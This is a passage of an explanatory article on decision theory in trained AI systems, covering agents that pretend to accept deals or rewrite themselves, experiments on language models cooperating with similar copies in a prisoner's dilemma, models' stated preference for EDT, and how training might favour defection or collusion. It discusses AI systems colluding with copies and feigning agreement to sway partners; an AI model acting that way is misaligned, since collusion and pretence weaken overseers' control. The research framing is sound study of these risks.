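| Achilles heels | None directly | A method for making the flaw last |

Property 2 requires an agent to pretend to accept deals, and none of these theories makes an agent do this. This requirement is hard to combine with property 5, because an agent that pretends in order to influence its partner also has a reason to rewrite itself if the partner can read its code.

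Cutting only the links to the agent's own later decisions wouldn't solve this. Suppose a hitchhiker designed that way meets a driver who can read its code. The hitchhiker expects the driver to help if it rewrites itself as an agent that pays. It also assumes that the rewrite won't change what it does in the city, so if its prior is that it will refuse to pay, it expects to keep the $1,000 as well. Rewriting itself then looks even better to it than to an ordinary CDT agent.

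LCDT avoids this, at least when the partner counts as an agent, by cutting the link to the partner too. That also removes any reason to pretend. A designer could keep that link and separately forbid the agent to rewrite itself, but property 5 would then come from the ban, not the decision theory. It would be simpler to drop the pretence, which the button test doesn't need.

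## How do trained language models behave on these problems?

Xu and Hubinger wrote their list for trained systems, which developers don't program with a decision theory. Developers train a large language model on text and then on rewards, so researchers have to infer from its answers which decision rule it follows, if any. Most of the evidence so far concerns the first property on the list, defecting against copies and taking both boxes.

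### A dilemma with a similarity score

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues had nine language models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The prompt gave a score for how similar the two players were, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, without explaining how it was measured. Of two further versions, one described the score as unavailable and the other didn't mention similarity. The team collected ten answers for each setting.

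When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest of the nine, defected essentially every time. The score changed this for most of them:

| Models | Cooperation as the stated score rises from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from never to always, reaching "always" somewhere between 60% and 80% |
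| GPT 5.4 mini | Never cooperates |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when the score is 80%, then falls back to 0% |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both choices at every score, cooperating slightly more as it rises |

Six of the nine models therefore lack Xu and Hubinger's first property when a prompt tells them that the other player is very similar to them. GPT 5.4 mini has the property, at least in this game. In its written reasoning, it tends to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whose choice it can't control, as a CDT agent does.

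Several of the cooperating models treated the score as the probability that the other player would choose as they did. They then had to assume something about what the other player does when the choices aren't linked. Suppose two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the score is b, the two assumptions that Kundu and colleagues found in the models' reasoning give these values:

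| If the choices aren't linked, the other player | Cooperating | Defecting | Cooperate when b is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects anyway (the usual assumption) | 2b | 1 | 50% |
| Does the opposite (a few cases) | 2b | b + 3(1 − b) = 3 − 2b | 75% |

The scores at which the six models began to cooperate every time are close to these thresholds, though mostly above the lower one.

Kundu and colleagues turn this style of reasoning into a definition. A shared strategy is stable if no player would gain by switching, assuming each other player also switches with probability b. When b is 0, this is the Nash equilibrium, in which each player takes the others' strategies as fixed. When b is 1, the only stable strategies are those that work best if everyone follows them. In their prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is the only stable strategy once b is above 1/2. They offer this as a description of how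 models behave and leave open whether it is rational, noting that a causal decision theorist would defect at any score.

Kindness doesn't seem to explain why the models cooperate. Another language model checked their reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was an important justification throughout, while the players' joint welfare was mostly absent. Superrationality, which also supports the button deal, became more common as the score rose and appeared in up to 96% of answers.

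But this game can't show whether a cooperating model follows EDT, FDT or UDT, since all three recommend cooperating with a close enough copy. Defection is ambiguous too, because an EDT agent that didn't believe the score would also defect. The model's written reasoning helps, but it may not describe what produced the choice. The payoffs are also only numbers in a prompt, so a model that cooperates here might not cooperate when its choice affects a reward it has learned to pursue.

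### Does the score have to mean anything?

If the models applied a decision theory consistently, the source of the similarity score should affect their choices. An EDT agent treats similarity only as evidence of what the other player will do, while an FDT agent considers whether the two choices depend on the same computation.

Kundu and colleagues repeated the game with five of the models, telling them that the score came from one of ten tests. Some were plausibly relevant, such as a set of Newcomb-like problems, and two were controls that compared sequences of random die rolls or coin tosses. The choice of test made little difference. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 identified the random sequences as uninformative, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%.

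Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the most. It had defected when an unexplained score was above 80%, but when the prompt named a test, it generally cooperated at high rates from 60% upwards. It is hard to think of a decision theory that recommends both patterns. Wording affected other models too. Some cooperated much less when the prompt described how different the players were instead of how similar, and three cooperated even when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

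These results suggest that the models respond partly to the word "similar", not only to what similarity implies. However, in a study by Za, Panos and Cuheln that Kundu and colleagues cite, cooperation depended on whether models expected the other player to share their reasoning, not on whether it was the same model. That is closer to what FDT recommends.

Outside an experiment, someone would have to measure the similarity. Kundu and colleagues tried two methods on the five models, then had the models play each other. One method counted how often two models gave the same answers to a test. The other showed each model its opponent's answers and explanations and asked it to judge how similar they were. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the models' answers differed so much that the first method led them to defect almost every time. They earned 1.02 on average, where each player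 gets 1 if both defect and 2 if both cooperate. When the models judged similarity themselves on the same test, they earned 1.62.

The models had judged themselves much more alike than their answers were. This matters more than the average cooperation rate for a designer who wants property 1. A model that defects against a stranger may stop if it reads the stranger's reasoning and finds it familiar, and many AI systems that interact will run on the same few underlying models.

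### Which theory do models say they favour?

Another approach is to ask models about decision theory directly. Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems that separately measures a model's capability (how well it works out what CDT and EDT recommend) and its attitude (which recommendation it favours). More capable models tended to favour EDT. According to Kundu and colleagues, Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026.

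In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's reason for running the test, which is that models that favour EDT might be better at cooperating with each other even without direct interaction. This could amplify some risks but also help with beneficial cooperation. The concern about risk is close to Xu and Hubinger's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, has no section on decision theory, but the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, includes a decision theory evaluation again.

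The trend weakens the hope that CDT-like behaviour will come by default. But a scale that runs from CDT to EDT can't show whether a model is moving towards EDT or towards FDT. Anthropic left FDT out because the questions require only basic familiarity with decision theory. In thezvi's post, Yudkowsky suggests checking whether a model agrees with CDT about smoking in the lesion case and with EDT about taking one box, since only an FDT agent would do both. The post also reports that Opus 4.7 answers "no" when asked whether it endorses EDT, and suggests that the capable models are moving towards something the scale doesn't capture.

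A member of the team behind the questions replied on LessWrong, where *Opus 4.7 Part 1* also appeared, that EDT and FDT almost always give the same answer on this set. The trend therefore fits a growing preference for either theory. The set contains very few problems like the smoking lesion, because EDT's supporters deny that it forbids smoking in realistic versions. It includes a few problems, such as Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging, where ordinary EDT gives different answers from updateless theories. The team was tentatively planning to add more such problems to measure updatelessness separately.

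Emery Cooper then went through the questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. Leaving out the questions that also measured something else, there were 17:

| How the theories relate on the question | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| EDT, its updateless version and FDT all agree | 13 |
| Ordinary EDT differs from its updateless version and from FDT | 2 |
| EDT and FDT differ because the question mentions EDT by name | 1 |
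| Unclear | 1 |

Most of Opus 4.7's departures from EDT are in cases where EDT and FDT agree. If it departed from EDT because it followed FDT, the departures should be concentrated where the two theories disagree. In one of the 13 departures, Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking in a version of the lesion case where, on Cooper's reading, both theories recommend smoking. These answers therefore give little support to the idea that Opus 4.7 follows FDT, although the set has too few cases where the theories disagree to rule it out.

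Cooper excluded another 16 questions as "confounded". In one, an AI assistant notices that its user's program will produce an agent that behaves more like CDT than EDT, and the question is whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which the scoring counts as favouring CDT. But a model could also answer "no" on the grounds that the user can decide for herself, or that the matter isn't important enough to mention.

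Even a perfect set of questions would measure only what a model endorses. A person can defend one-boxing in a seminar and then take both boxes. Likewise, a model's answers about decision theory may reflect the arguments in its training text more than how it chooses during a task.

### What does training reward?

A commenter on Xu and Hubinger's post argued that policy-gradient training, the standard way of training language models on rewards, would reinforce defection in a system that seeks reward. This kind of training makes an act more likely when it earns more reward than the alternatives did.

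The button game shows why. Suppose an agent presses the button with probability p in each episode, independently of what it did before. Its predecessor also pressed with probability p, so on average

pressing earns 1 − 10p, and refraining earns −10p.

Pressing always earns 1 more in the current episode, so training keeps raising p, even though the agent's average reward is −9p. An agent that starts at p = 0.1 averages −0.9, and training drives it towards pressing every time and averaging −9. Each adjustment reinforces the act that did better in its own episode, without counting the penalty that pressing causes in the next one.

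The result is different if developers select among whole policies, by running several versions of the agent through separate long series of episodes and keeping the one with the best average. In the button game, that version always refrains. The commenter said that population-based training, which trains many versions in parallel and copies the better ones, might produce collusion through this kind of selection. In support, the commenter cited *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, an older paper by Krueger and colleagues that tests learning systems on a similar dilemma.

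The commenter thought that current training also favours refusing to pay in Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging, if the system meets such cases in training. In the mugging, an agent that pays after tails loses 100 in that episode. It receives the 10,000 in other episodes, where it has no decision to make, so training never credits that money to paying. Selection among whole policies would favour the agent that pays, because it averages 4,950 per episode.

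The commenter expected training to put little or no pressure on how a system handles anthropic uncertainty. They guessed that any incentives that might tempt a system that suspects it is in a simulation would favor the same behavior that training rewards. If so, a system could reason about who it is throughout training without losing reward for it, and property 3 would have to come from something other than training.

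### When reward learning favours cooperation

The argument about policy gradients depends on whether the other agent's act varies with the agent's own. In the button game, the predecessor's act didn't, so pressing earned more. If developers instead train an agent in the copy dilemma against an exact copy that receives the same random numbers, the two always make the same choice. Cooperating then earns more, so the same training method teaches the agent to cooperate.

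In Newcomb's problem, too, a learner can come to act like a CDT agent or an EDT agent, depending on what the predictor can see. If the predictor knows only the agent's probability p of one-boxing and fills the opaque box with that probability, one-boxing earns 1,000,000p on average and two-boxing earns 1,000 more. A learner that compares these averages comes to take both boxes. If the predictor foresees the particular choice with 99% accuracy, one-boxing earns far more on average, and the learner comes to take one box. In both cases it has no decision theory and just repeats the choice that has earned more.

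Most experimental and theoretical work on these problems in reinforcement learning has studied predictors that respond to the policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues that, in such environments, learners that estimate the value of each act can settle only on ratifiable policies and may miss the best policy. Always taking one box isn't ratifiable against a predictor that sees only p, because an agent sure that the box is full would gain 1,000 by taking both.

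Aryal and colleagues built a different kind of learner, which keeps a set of hypotheses without assigning probabilities to all of them and chooses the policy that does best in the worst case. When an observation rules out some outcomes, the learner carries their value forward, so its judgement after the observation agrees with its judgement before. This resembles UDT, which doesn't update on observations. In Newcomb's problem, the learner found the best strategy and did better than agents following classical decision theories. Learning from reward therefore doesn't have to lead to two-boxing. However, this learner is a proof of concept for small problems with no sequence of states, and it isn't a language model.

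The argument that training favours defection doesn't strictly conflict with the six models' cooperation at high similarity scores. The commenter assumed that the system seeks reward and isn't trying to protect its goals from being changed by training, and that training includes sufficiently similar situations with other agents. Released models may never have been rewarded or penalised for defecting against a copy, in which case their cooperation could come from arguments they learned from text. Developers could test this by training a model on many such dilemmas, with each player's choice drawn independently, and then repeating the test with similarity scores. If the commenter is right, the model should defect even at 100%.
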